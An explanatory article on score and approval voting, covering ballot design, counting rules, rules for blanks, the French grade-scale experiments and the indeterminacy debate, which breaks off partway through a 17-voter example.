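# Score voting and approval voting: how ratings ballots work and how they compare with ranked and single-choice ballots

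## What does a voter mark on each kind of ballot?

In score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 5, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. Approval voting is score voting with only two levels. Voters mark every candidate they approve of, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Both methods are rare in public elections. Voters there usually get a single-choice ballot, which lets them mark only one candidate, or less often a ranked ballot, on which they put the candidates in order.

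*Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002), a handbook chapter by two scholars who did much to develop approval voting, defines a voting procedure by the ballots a voter may cast and the rule that turns those ballots into a winner. Separating the two is useful because the same ranked ballots can be counted in several ways, and the simplest count, adding up numbers, works on several kinds of ballot.

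### One voter, four ballots

Take a voter, Maria, and five candidates for mayor. Maria thinks Adams would be excellent and Baker very nearly as good. Clark is a long way behind those two, and Davis and Evans are a little worse than Clark and equally bad. Her four ballots might look like this:

| Candidate | Maria's opinion | Single-choice | Approval | Ranked | Score, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
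| Adams | excellent | X | X | 1 | 5 |
| Baker | almost as good | | X | 2 | 4 |
| Clark | poor | | | 3 | 1 |
| Davis | bad | | | 4 | 0 |
| Evans | bad | | | 5 | 0 |

On a single-choice ballot, such as the City of St. Louis' *August 2022 All Races Combined Ballot* (2022), the instruction "(VOTE FOR ONE)" appears under the title of each office. An approval ballot can keep the same names and ovals and change only that instruction. Reform Fargo's *Initiative Petition to the City Auditor, City of Fargo, North Dakota*, for the measure that brought in approval voting there in 2018, prescribed the wording "Vote for ALL the names you approve of". Maria has marked Adams and Baker. She could also have marked Adams alone or added Clark, and the instruction has no guidance on which of these to choose.

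A ranked ballot needs an instruction such as "Rank the candidates in order of preference, with 1 for your first choice." Maria has no preference between Davis and Evans, so she ranks them in the order they are listed on the ballot.

A 0 to 5 score ballot might carry the instruction "Score each candidate from 0 (worst) to 5 (best)." A longer version comes from an experiment on the day of the 2004 US presidential election, when Warren Smith, a mathematician and advocate of score voting, and his colleague Douglas Greene collected score ballots from people who had just voted on Long Island, New York. *What if the 2004 US presidential election had been held using Range ...* (Smith, Quintal and Greene, 2005) reproduces the sheet. It lists seven candidates with a space beside each and defines 100 as "great", 50 as "middling" and 0 as "terrible". The main instruction is "Fill in score between 0 and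 100 on EVERY slot." The sheet also includes a worked example of the count. Jane gives A, B and C scores of 100, 0 and 25, and Tom gives them 13, 99 and 100, so C wins with 125 points to A's 113 and B's 99.

### Counting single-choice and ranked ballots

Under plurality voting, voters mark one candidate on a single-choice ballot, and the candidate with the most marks wins, even with less than half of the vote. In New York's 1970 US Senate election, James Buckley won with 39 percent of the vote, to 37 percent for Richard Ottinger and 24 percent for Charles Goodell.

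Instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked choice voting, is the best-known count of ranked ballots. Officials first sort the ballots by the candidate ranked first. If one candidate has more than half, that candidate wins. If not, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest ballots and move each of those ballots to the highest-ranked candidate still in the race, then check again for a majority and repeat. Suppose Maria is one of 100 voters, all of whom rank all five candidates:

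| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 34 | 34 | 38 | 55 |
| Baker | 17 | 23 | 23 | out |
| Clark | 9 | out | | |
| Davis | 28 | 31 | 39 | 45 |
| Evans | 12 | 12 | out | |

Clark is eliminated first. Six of Clark's nine ballots rank Baker next and three rank Davis next, so they go to those candidates. Evans is eliminated second. Eight of Evans's twelve ballots go to Davis and four go to Adams, which briefly puts Davis in the lead. Then Baker is eliminated, 17 of Baker's 23 ballots go to Adams, and Adams wins with 55. Maria's ballot counts for Adams in every round, so her rankings of the other four candidates are never used.

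Descriptions of the method differ on when to stop eliminating candidates. In *Range voting*, Smith (2000) continues until one candidate is left, while in *Going from Theory to Practice*, Brams and Fishburn (2003) stop at the first majority. Both rules elect the same winner, because a candidate who holds more than half of the remaining ballots can never later have the fewest. The method also has several older names, including the Hare system, the alternative vote and the single transferable vote, though the last more often means a related method for filling several seats.

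Ranked ballots also make it possible to compare the candidates two at a time. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every rival in these comparisons, with more voters ranking the candidate above the rival than below. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French theorist, argued that such a candidate ought to win. A majority favourite, whom more than half of the voters like best, is always a Condorcet winner, because that same majority prefers the candidate to each rival. But a Condorcet winner can be the first choice of few voters. With five candidates there are ten pairs to compare. The last round in the table compares one pair, with Adams beating Davis by 55 to 45. The instant-runoff count does not compare the other nine, so the table alone cannot establish whether Adams is the Condorcet winner.

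There may be no Condorcet winner. Brams and Fishburn give the standard example: three voters rank the candidates *abc*, *cab* and *bca*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*.

A third way to use ranked ballots is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary. It is easy to confuse with score voting because both add up points, but the ranks determine the points in a Borda count, whereas score voters choose the numbers themselves. With five candidates, each ballot gives 4 points to the candidate ranked first, then 3, 2, 1 and 0. Maria's ranking would give Adams 4, Baker 3, Clark 2, Davis 1 and Evans 0. Baker gets only one point more than Clark, although Maria thinks the two are far apart (her score ballot has them at 4 and 1). Davis gets one point more than Evans only because of the order of names on the paper.

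### What each ballot can and cannot record

The ballots differ in which ties they require or allow. On the single-choice ballot, Maria has to treat Baker like Davis and Evans, which badly misrepresents her views. On the approval ballot, she can rate Adams and Baker equally, but then she can't show that she likes Adams slightly more. A complete ranking allows no ties, although some rules for ranked ballots let voters give two candidates the same rank. On a score ballot, ties are optional if the scale has at least as many levels as there are candidates. With seven candidates and the six levels from 0 to 5, at least two candidates must share a score, so a voter with a strict order of all seven cannot express it.

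The main reason for wanting a score ballot is that it records how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Smith and colleagues describe a voter who prefers A to B "only by a little" and B to C by a lot. A single-choice ballot records only the vote for A. A ranking records the order of the candidates but not the distances between them. An approval ballot separates approved from unapproved candidates but doesn't show how wide the gap is. A score ballot shows both Maria's one-point gap between Adams and Baker and her three-point gap between Baker and Clark.

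Theorists have long disputed whether those numbers mean the same thing from one voter to the next. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work shaped modern voting theory, held that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's has no meaning, and he built his theory on preference rankings alone. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, answers that any decision short of unanimity has winners and losers, so we can't avoid weighing one against the other. He also points out that teachers' marks are routinely added up on a common scale. This seems to me the weaker defence, because teachers can at least share a standard for what a mark means.

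The ballots also differ in how a voter can mark a candidate she knows nothing about. If Maria had never heard of Evans, the empty oval on her single-choice or approval ballot would look the same as a rejection, and a complete ranking would force her to place Evans somewhere. On a score ballot she could leave the space blank, which looks different from a 0, though the rules may count it as one. *Range voting*, a short encyclopedia entry by Smith with the same title as the 2000 paper, mentions a variant with an "X" for "no opinion". The 2004 experiment suggests that voters would use such an option. Smith told the people he approached that they could guess, write 0 or 50, or leave a space empty. Of his 68 respondents, 63 scored George W. Bush, but only 45 scored Michael Badnarik, the Libertarian.

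### How many different ballots there are

The number of ways to fill in each ballot gives a rough measure of its room for expression. With five candidates:

- A single-choice ballot allows 5 choices, or 6 if one counts an empty ballot.
- An approval ballot allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, since the voter either marks or does not mark each candidate.
- A complete ranking allows 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. If the rules permit ties, the number rises to 541.
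- A 0 to 5 score ballot allows 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776.

In 1978 Brams and Fishburn noted in *Approval Voting* that approving of everyone has the same effect on the result as approving of no one, which leaves 31 effectively different approval ballots. Similarly, adding one point to all five of a voter's scores leaves every margin between candidates unchanged, so only the 7,776 − 3,125 = 4,651 score ballots with at least one 0 differ from one another in effect.

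A ballot that can be filled out in more ways lets voters express more, but it doesn't necessarily produce better results. Instant-runoff voting and the Borda count start from the same 120 rankings and can elect different candidates, so we can't judge which result is better by the number of possible ballots. Voters may also leave many of the options unused. Smith's 68 respondents in 2004, including Smith himself, gave 364 scores on a scale with 101 levels. Of these, 193 were 0, 35 were 100, and all but four were multiples of five.

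### Origins and names

Voters in Venice used a form of approval voting in the thirteenth century, but the modern proposal dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when several people arrived at it separately. Guy Ottewell wrote a pamphlet in 1968, first published in 1977, that its publisher, Universal Workshop, calls the first statement of the idea. Robert Weber arrived at it as a graduate student at Cornell University. Weber (1995) recalls in *Approval Voting* that Buckley's 39 percent victory in New York and the 1971 race for mayor of Ithaca prompted him. In Ithaca, the Democratic nominee won with 29.1 percent, the Republican nominee had 28.9 percent, and three independents shared the rest.

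Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, started from a different scheme, negative voting, in which a voter casts one vote either for or against a candidate. He and Weber met at a Cornell workshop in the summer of 1976 and saw that negative and approval voting are equivalent with three candidates, because a vote against one has the same effect as votes for the other two. With four candidates the schemes differ, because only approval voting lets a voter support exactly two. Brams began working with Peter Fishburn in 1977, and their 1978 article in the *American Political Science Review* was the first extended formal analysis of approval voting in a leading journal of political science. Brams and Fishburn write that Weber apparently coined the term "approval voting", and they count three other analysts who worked on the idea independently in the 1970s.

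The name "range voting" comes from Smith's 2000 paper, in which each voter gives every candidate any real number from −1 to +1 and the candidate with the highest sum wins. If every voter scores every candidate, converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 changes the totals but not the winner.

Hillinger proposed the name "utilitarian voting" for all methods in which voters may give any candidate any score on the scale. On this view, plurality voting is also a scoring method, with scores of 0 and 1, but each voter may give only one 1. Approval voting uses the same scores without that restriction. Hillinger kept the name "evaluative voting" for his preferred scale of −1, 0 and +1, but other writers use it for any numerical scale, as a synonym for score voting.

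## How are score ballots counted, and what must the rules settle first?

Officials count score ballots one candidate at a time. If *k* voters gave a candidate the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ, then:

- total = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ
- average = total ÷ *k*

The two formulas can elect different winners only if some voters leave blanks, because otherwise *k* is the same for every candidate.

To count by hand, officials first set aside any ballots that the rules make void. For each candidate they tally how many ballots show each score, multiply each score by its tally and add up the products, which gives the total. If the rules call for averages, they then divide by the number of voters who scored that candidate. Suppose 100 voters use a 0 to 5 scale and two of the candidates have these tallies:

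| Score | Adams | Clark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Blank | 5 | 40 |

Adams's total is 10 + 10 + 45 + 80 + 125 = 270, and Clark's is 5 + 10 + 45 + 60 + 50 = 170. Dividing by the 95 voters who scored Adams and the 60 who scored Clark gives averages of 2.84 and 2.83. Adams leads by 100 points on totals but by less than a hundredth of a point on averages.

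### Adding up the polling places

A polling place has to report only two numbers per candidate: the sum of the scores and the number of voters who scored that candidate. The city then adds up the sums and the counts separately. Local averages would not be enough. If ten voters in one place give a candidate an average of 9 and 90 voters in another give an average of 4, the citywide average is 4.5, but averaging the two local averages would give 6.5.

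An instant-runoff count can't be split up this way. A polling place can report its first choices on election night, but it can't work out the next round alone, because eliminations depend on the citywide count, and the eliminated candidate may be leading locally. Working out later transfers from local reports requires knowing how many ballots had each ranking. With five candidates, and voters free to stop after any rank, there are 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 possible rankings. With ten candidates there are almost ten million, although no polling place can have more different rankings than it has ballots. Officials therefore usually bring the ballots, or electronic records of them, to one place to count them.

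This is a feature of instant-runoff voting, not of ranked ballots in general. To find a Condorcet winner among five candidates, a polling place could report how many voters prefer each candidate to each rival, which takes 20 numbers.

Adding up scores at each polling place makes the count easier to check, because party observers can watch each tally and anyone can add up the published totals afterwards. This advantage over ranked voting is smaller where machines read the ballots and officials publish every ranking in a file. Counting a score election by hand is slow, since the counters have to read a number for every candidate on every ballot.

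### What should a blank be worth?

Suppose 100 voters use a 0 to 10 scale. All of them score candidate A, with an average of 6. Only 40 score candidate B, with an average of 7.5. The winner depends on the rule for blanks:

| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, blanks add nothing | 600 | 300 | A wins |
| Highest average of the scores given | 6 | 7.5 | B wins |
| Highest average, but half the voters must have scored the candidate | 6 | not eligible | A wins |
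| Highest total, blanks count as 5 | 600 | 600 | tie |

B would overtake A if the 60 voters who left B blank would have given B an average above 5 had they known the candidate. The total counts their blanks as 0, while the average treats them as if they agreed with the 40 who did score B. Both assumptions are probably wrong. The people who have heard of an obscure candidate are likely to include many of that candidate's supporters, so their average is probably too high for the electorate as a whole. But there is little reason to think that everyone else would give B the lowest possible score.

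The case for counting blanks as zero is that a winner should need broad support, that voters who skip a candidate usually don't mean to help that candidate, and that the count is simpler. Averaging only the scores given lets voters who know nothing about B leave the judgement to those who do, so B doesn't lose merely for being unknown. Some voters in French pilots have asked for such a no-opinion option.

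Ranking candidates by average score requires a further safeguard, because a candidate whose only score is a 10 would have a perfect average. Requiring a minimum number of scorers prevents this, but it can also mean that a voter who dislikes a candidate does better to leave that candidate blank than to give a 0. Suppose the minimum is 50 scorers, and 49 of the 100 voters have given B scores that add up to 367. B is not eligible, so A wins with an average of 6. If a fiftieth voter then gives B a 0, B's average falls from 7.49 to 7.34, but B becomes eligible and wins.

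A smoother alternative is to add a fixed number of imaginary zeros to every candidate's scores before taking the average. In the original example, 20 imaginary zeros give both candidates an average of exactly 5, and with any more, A wins. Little-known candidates still face a handicap, but it shrinks as more voters score them. An extra 0 from a voter can never help a candidate. But the number of imaginary zeros is arbitrary and hard to explain on a ballot.

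The Bavarian branch of Germany's Pirate Party used a different kind of minimum for its 2025 federal election list. For fourth place and below, members scored candidates from 0 to 10, and the party ranked them by average score and left out anyone who averaged below 5. This rule keeps out candidates whom the scorers think poorly of, but it doesn't guard against obscure ones. B in the example above would pass easily.

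The rules can also forbid blanks. Piratenpartei Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Wahlordnung Aufstellungsversammlung Liste für Mecklenburg Vorpommern*, which sets out how another state branch of the party orders its candidates, requires exactly one cross in every row, for either No or Yes with 0 to 6 points. Candidates need more Yes than No votes to get onto the list, and their points determine their order. A Yes with 0 points therefore adds nothing to a candidate's total but still helps the candidate qualify. Members can abstain only on the whole list, by handing in no ballot or a void one.

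Rejecting any ballot with an empty row avoids the question of what a blank means, but it forces voters to guess at scores for candidates they don't know. That may be acceptable at a party meeting where every candidate gets at least ten minutes to speak. In a public election, it could invalidate many ballots. In the 2004 Long Island experiment, a third of respondents did not score the Libertarian candidate.

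If a blank adds nothing to a candidate's total, its effect depends on where the scale starts. On a 0 to 10 scale, a blank is equal to the worst score. On a 1 to 10 scale, it is worse than the worst score, so a voter who gives a hated candidate a 1 helps that candidate slightly compared with leaving the score blank. On a scale from −1 to +1, a blank falls in the middle. Both the rules and the ballot should therefore state the value of a blank.

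### Double marks and ties

A voter might mark both 3 and 4 for the same candidate. The strictest response is to void the whole ballot, as in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. This is easy to apply and requires no judgement from the counters, but it discards clear scores for all the other candidates. Since no score on the ballot depends on another, officials can instead treat the doubtful row as blank and count the rest. But where blanks count as zero, the candidate then gets 0 instead of 3 or 4. Taking the lower mark stays closer to what the voter probably meant, and no candidate gets more points than the voter marked. It works less well when a candidate is marked both 0 and 5, because the voter may have misread the scale or tried to correct a mistake.

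Exact ties become rare as the number of voters grows, but rounding can create false ones. Adams averages 270/95 and Clark averages 170/60, and both round to 2.8. Officials can avoid the problem by cross-multiplying the fractions instead of rounding them. Adams is ahead because 270 × 60 = 16,200 is more than 170 × 95 = 16,150.

For a real tie, drawing lots is quick and favours nobody. Electing the tied candidate with more top scores uses information already on the tally sheets, but it favours a candidate with devoted supporters and many opponents over one whom most voters find fairly good. A third option is to elect the candidate whom more voters scored above the other. This has the appeal of majority rule, but the score totals don't show how many voters preferred each candidate, so officials would have to go back to the ballots.

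### The 2012 French experiment

The choice of scale is harder to settle by argument, because it depends on how people use numbers. Much of the evidence comes from France. During the first round of the presidential election on 22 April 2012, researchers set up booths and a ballot box at five polling stations and invited people who had just voted to vote again under different rules. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports that 2,340 of the 4,319 voters accepted.

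Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot for the ten official candidates. The score scale differed by town, and voters had received letters in advance explaining which rules they would try. The researchers asked participants to treat the exercise like a real vote, and did not ask for their "true" opinions. A blank counted as 0 on every score ballot, and this was stated on the ballot.

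The team's first account of the results, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2012), in *Compte-rendu de l’expérimentation des votes par approbation et par note*, gives the number of times each grade appeared. The shares below include blanks, and for Strasbourg they divide the scale into 0–6, 7–13 and 14–20:

| Town | Stations | Participants | Scale | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
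| Saint-Étienne | 1 | 387 | 0, 1, 2 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Louvigny | 2 | 930 | −1, 0, 1 | 38% | 40% | 23% |
| Strasbourg | 2 | 1,023 | 0 to 20 | 56% | 26% | 18% |

These raw figures mix the effect of the scale with differences between the towns. The volunteers also weren't representative of the country. Only 6 percent of those who disclosed their official vote had chosen Marine Le Pen, compared with 18 percent nationally. To compare the scales, the researchers used only the 1,294 participants with usable answers about their official vote, and weighted them so that each town matched the national result. In Strasbourg, each Le Pen voter counted as 4.67 people and each voter for the Green candidate, Eva Joly, as 0.29. With such unequal weights, a few unusual ballots can move the results, and the weighting can't correct for differences between towns that are unrelated to the official vote.

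One finding compares each voter's two ballots, so it depends less on comparing towns. The researchers called a pair of ballots inconsistent if the voter gave a higher score to a candidate they had not approved than to one they had. This happened in 3.8 percent of cases in Saint-Étienne, 3.4 percent in Louvigny and 8.9 percent in Strasbourg. A 21-level scale gives voters more chances to slip, and many of the Strasbourg reversals were slight. Still, some participants there told the researchers they found it hard to grade so finely.

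### Negative numbers

Adding 1 to each grade turns the scale −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 2. The two scales have the same order and spacing, but voters used them differently. After weighting and conversion to the 0 to 2 scale, the average grade was 46 percent higher in Louvigny (0.82) than in Saint-Étienne (0.56).

Some of this gap comes from the rule for blanks, which gave an unscored candidate the middle grade in Louvigny and the lowest in Saint-Étienne. The researchers could not remove the blanks, because the data often did not show whether a voter had chosen a 0 or left a blank. They looked instead at the candidates each voter had approved on the other ballot, reasonably assuming that voters had graded those deliberately. In Louvigny, 73 percent of voters gave the top grade to every candidate they approved. In Saint-Étienne, 53 percent gave at least one approved candidate the middle grade and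 none the lowest. Voters apparently felt that supporting a candidate required a positive number. The middle grade was positive on Saint-Étienne's scale from 0 to 2, but only the top grade was positive on Louvigny's scale from −1 to 1.

The gap also varied by candidate. Le Pen and Nicolas Sarkozy, who had firm supporters and many firm opponents, averaged about the same on both scales. The five least-known candidates averaged 80 to 321 percent higher on the scale with a negative grade.

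A second experiment, at the 2017 presidential election, removed the two main doubts about this result. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, assigned the ballots at random within the same polling stations and counted every blank as the lowest grade, even when that was −1. In Strasbourg, 1,016 participants each got one of four scales: 0 to 2, −1 to 1, 0 to 3 or −1 to 2. On the three-level scales, including a negative grade raised the scores of all six minor candidates. Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.14 out of 2 on the 0 to 2 scale and the equivalent of 0.37 on the −1 to 1 scale. On the four-level scales, including a negative grade raised the scores of five of the six. Le Pen's score did not change significantly in either comparison.

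So the blank rule can't explain the whole effect. Many voters who would give an unfamiliar candidate a 0 when 0 is the lowest grade are unwilling to give that candidate a −1, though they will readily give one to a candidate they strongly oppose. The tendency to save approval for the top grade was less stable, appearing with the scale −1, 0, 1 but not consistently with −1, 0, 1, 2, which has two positive grades.

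The 2017 ballots also show why officials must not change the meaning of a blank after the vote. Many participants never marked the lowest grade, because leaving a row blank had the same effect. Baujard and colleagues calculate that counting those blanks as the middle grade would have greatly raised Le Pen's score.

People answering opinion polls are similarly reluctant to use negative numbers. Smith (2013), in *Rating Scale Research relevant to score voting*, describes a survey in which 412 Germans rated six politicians by telephone or post. The average rating was 5.6 on a scale from −5 to +5, after conversion to 0 to 10, and 5.0 on a scale that ran from 0 to 10. The politicians were prominent, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

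Negative grades let voters distinguish opposition from indifference, and participants in French experiments tended to like having them. But they also make being unknown less of a handicap for a candidate, especially if blanks count as 0. Rule-writers who want negative grades can reduce this effect by not counting blanks as 0.

### How many levels?

Lengthening a scale that starts at 0 has much less effect on the results. When the 2012 researchers divided Strasbourg's 0 to 20 scale into three bands, the weighted shares were 59.7, 23.3 and 17.0 percent, almost the same as the 60.7, 22.3 and 17.1 percent for the three grades in Saint-Étienne. In the 2017 experiment, little-known candidates did slightly better on longer scales. François Asselineau, for example, received 6 percent of the possible points on a 0 to 3 scale and 9 percent on a 0 to 5 scale. The five major candidates' scores hardly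 differed between the two scales.

Strasbourg's voters also left much of the long scale unused, even though French schools mark on the same 0 to 20 scale. Leaving aside the zeros, which include blanks, about 42 percent of the grades were 5, 10, 15 or 20, compared with the 20 percent expected if voters had used all twenty positive grades equally. Voters seemed to use roughly one other grade in each gap between these round numbers, so Baujard and colleagues suggested that nine levels would suit most people better than 21.

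The participants' own preferences also suggest that 21 levels is probably too many. In Strasbourg, 35 percent preferred approval voting and 28 percent preferred scoring from 0 to 20, with most of the rest liking both. In the two towns with three-level scales, more participants preferred scoring than approval voting, by 38 to 26 percent in Saint-Étienne and 35 to 25 percent in Louvigny. No town tried a scale of intermediate length, so these answers can't identify the best number of levels.

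For scales in between, most of the evidence comes from market research and psychology. Smith's 2013 review covers about 100 papers, of which he says he read about ten carefully. In one of them, a 1980 survey of the field, Eli Cox concluded that no single number of levels is best for every purpose, that two or three are generally too few, and that going beyond nine adds little. In a later experiment, Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman had 149 people rate shops and restaurants on scales with 2 to 11 levels, and on one with 101, then repeated the questionnaire two weeks later to see whether the answers were stable. Scales with two, three or four levels did worst on most measures, and those with seven to ten gave the most stable answers. Respondents liked ten levels best overall. They rated the 101-level scale the most expressive, but also the slowest and hardest to use.

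Smith concludes that the best ballot has ten levels, from 0 to 9, the scale the Green Party of Utah uses to elect its officers. He published the review on his own site, which campaigns for score voting, but he had previously favoured 0 to 99 and did not expect this conclusion. The evidence for ten levels over nine is weak. When Smith compared the scales on eight measures from Preston and Colman's experiment, nine and ten tied, and ten moved ahead only after he gave slightly more weight to the respondents' own judgements. The evidence for a range of roughly five to eleven levels is stronger, but it comes mainly from people rating products, often one at a time, whereas voters see all the candidates at once and know that their scores will help decide who wins.

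Another disadvantage of a longer scale is that fewer voters may use both ends of it. At Hérouville-Saint-Clair in 2017, 84 percent of voters with a 0 to 3 scale used both ends, but only 65 percent did so with a 0 to 5 scale. Almost everyone gave at least one candidate a 0, so the difference was at the top. Many voters with the longer scale did not think even their favourite deserved a 5. On that scale, a voter whose scores run only from 0 to 3 can change the margin between two candidates by at most three points, while a voter who uses the whole scale can change it by five.

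Baujard and colleagues think this departs from the principle that each vote should count equally. Sylvain Spinelli, head of a French association that promotes a scale from −2 to +2, replies that a voter may choose to abstain "just a bit" and leave more of the decision to others. That is a good answer for voters who know what they are giving up. But Spinelli accepts that some may confuse voting with marking schoolwork, and the ballot could warn them that a low top score reduces their influence.

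### Labels and layout

The ballot must at least show which end of the scale is good. Smith's review recommends putting words only at the two ends, partly because labels in between slowed people down in web surveys and made their ratings more scattered. Words can also mean different things to different groups of voters, while a number's effect on the total is fixed. But with numbers alone, voters must decide for themselves what counts as a 6.

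Describing the middle of the scale may change how often people use it. In University of Iowa telephone polls between 1998 and 2000, interviewers told respondents that 50 out of 100 was neutral, and 50 was the most common score. In score polls that closely imitate elections, the most common score has usually been 0. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the Iowa polls asked only about well-known politicians and let people skip any name they did not recognise.

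The scale should run in the same direction on every ballot, since some studies have found that reversing it shifts ratings by around 5 percent. The size of the paper can also limit the number of levels. When researchers developed a scale for US soldiers to rate their food in the 1940s and 1950s, eleven levels worked slightly better than nine, but they settled for nine because the labels for eleven would not fit across government paper eight inches wide.

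## What changes when the ballot has only two marks?

On an approval ballot, a mark counts as 1 and an empty oval as 0. With only two levels, the rules can be simpler than those for longer scales. Every voter scores every candidate, so totals and averages always elect the same winner. Nobody can give one candidate two different scores, and a polling place has to report only one number per candidate.

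An approval ballot can look the same as a single-choice ballot apart from its instruction, as in Fargo. If a voter marks two names, officials count both, whereas on a single-choice ballot they can't count either. This saves some votes that would otherwise be void, but it also hides some mistakes. Someone who marks Adams by accident and then marks Baker has cast a valid vote for both. Someone who marks one name out of habit, without reading the instruction, casts the same ballot as a voter who approves of only one candidate.

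Weber points out that most voting machines can count approval ballots without special modification. Many places already elect several judges or commissioners at once, and officials set the machines to accept as many marks as there are seats. For approval voting, they would set that limit to the number of candidates.

### Where to draw the line

The cost of the shorter scale falls on voters whose opinions come in more than two grades. Take a voter who would score four candidates 10, 7, 4 and 0. On a 0 to 10 ballot she can write those numbers down. On an approval ballot she has to draw a line somewhere between A and D, and she has three honest ways to do it:

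| She approves | Pairs her ballot separates | Pairs it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| A | A–B, A–C, A–D | B–C, B–D, C–D |
| A and B | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | A–B, C–D |
| A, B and C | A–D, B–D, C–D | A–B, A–C, B–C |

With only two marks, a voter who prefers A to B, and B to D, whom she thinks terrible, can't show both preferences. She can approve only A, which treats B the same as D, or approve both A and B, which helps B against D but no longer helps A against B.

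Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, call a ballot "sincere" if a voter who approves of a candidate also approves of everyone she likes better. All three ballots are sincere in this sense. A voter with a strict order of *n* candidates has *n* − 1 sincere approval ballots, leaving aside those that approve of everyone or no one, but only one sincere ranked ballot. If she wants to affect the result, she can decide how far down her order to approve based on who is likely to win.

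Weber's calculations give some idea of how much the two-level scale loses. He assumed a large electorate and three candidates, with each voter's opinion of each candidate drawn independently from a uniform distribution. He measured how much better off the average voter is with the elected candidate than with one picked at random, as a share of the largest improvement possible. Plurality voting achieved 75 percent, the Borda count 86.6 percent and approval voting 87.5 percent. A method that lets voters give 4 points to their favourite, either 3 or 1 to their second choice and 0 to the last achieved 90.1 percent. In this model, letting voters grade the middle candidate gains less than three percentage points over approval voting.

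The model's assumptions favor approval voting, though. Every voter in it approves of the candidates she likes more than the average of the field. Real voters may not follow one rule so consistently, and real candidates tend to come in groups that appeal to the same people.

### Nine voters and two winners

Moving the line between approved and unapproved candidates can change the winner. Suppose five of nine voters prefer A, then B, then C, and the other four prefer B, then C, then A.

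| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approve of one candidate | 5 | 4 | 0 | A |
| All approve of two candidates | 5 | 9 | 4 | B |

The nine voters have the same preferences in both rows and vote honestly in both. A always gets 5 approvals, so B wins if just two of A's five supporters also approve of B.

Whether B ought to win depends on how much the voters like each candidate, which the rankings don't show. Suppose the nine voters score the candidates from 0 to 10, and the four give B a 10 and A a 0. If A's five supporters give A a 10 and B a 9, B wins by 85 to 50. If they give B only a 1, A wins by 50 to 45. So score voting can also elect different winners from the same rankings, but it does so because the voters have reported different opinions. Under approval voting, the winner can change even when the voters' opinions stay the same. If all five think B is worth a 7, B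 wins the score election by 75 to 50, but the approval result depends on how many of them consider a 7 good enough to approve.

### Is the result indeterminate or responsive?

Two mathematicians at Northwestern University turned this feature into a general case against approval voting. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, start with 15 voters. Six prefer A, then C, then B. Five prefer B, then C, then A. Four prefer C, then B, then A. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 9 to 6 and B by 10 to 5, yet any of the three can win an approval election:

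| Who approves of a second choice | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Two of C's four supporters | 6 | 7 | 4 | B |
| Three of A's six supporters | 6 | 5 | 7 | C |

Saari and Van Newenhizen slightly overstate the case when they write that these voters can produce any order of finish. A can't finish first with C second and B third, because C would need fewer than A's 6 votes but more than B's total, which is at least 5. The exception disappears if each group is twice as large, and it doesn't affect their main point.

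A voting method is "completely indeterminate" if there is some set of voters whose honest ballots could produce every possible order of finish without any change in their rankings. With five candidates, there are 120 possible orders. A theorem establishes that, with three or more candidates, every method that lets voters choose between different ways of turning a ranking into points is completely indeterminate. An approval voter with three candidates can choose between 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0. A score voter has more choices, so the theorem covers score voting too. It also covers the Borda count if officials accept ballots that rank only some of the candidates and adjust the points accordingly.

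A second theorem shows that the problem can arise even when there is a Condorcet winner. Saari and Van Newenhizen conclude that such a candidate might win an approval election only by accident, and that these defects are serious enough to rule out the method as a reform. An earlier version, *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting* (Saari and Van Newenhizen, 1985), described the outcome as random. "Indeterminate" is more accurate because nothing is left to chance once voters have marked their ballots.

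Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, accept the mathematics but see it as a virtue that the same rankings can lead to different winners, because voters can then respond to how strongly they feel. A voter who thinks her second choice nearly as good as her first can approve of both, while a voter with the same ranking who thinks the second choice dreadful can approve of only the first. They also argue that this freedom removes the incentive to misrepresent one's preferences. Using data from a then-recent election, they argue that the Borda count, which Saari and Van Newenhizen regard more favourably, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters.

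Brams and Sanver later found a way to test whether a candidate could win with honest ballots. The test uses the honest ballots most favourable to that candidate. Everyone who ranks the candidate last approves only of their own favourite, and everyone else approves of the candidate and all those they like better. A candidate who doesn't win or tie on these ballots can't do so on any honest ballots. In the nine-voter case, C gets 4 votes to A's 5, so C can't win wherever honest voters draw the line between approval and disapproval. A Condorcet winner always passes the test, but a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison can also pass, as A does in the 15-voter case.

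Fixing the number of marks would remove the indeterminacy, but it can also shut out a Condorcet winner. Brams and Sanver give an example with 17 voters:

- 6 prefer A, then B, then C.
- 4 prefer B, then A, then C.
- 4 prefer B, then C, then A.
- 3 prefer C, then A, then B.

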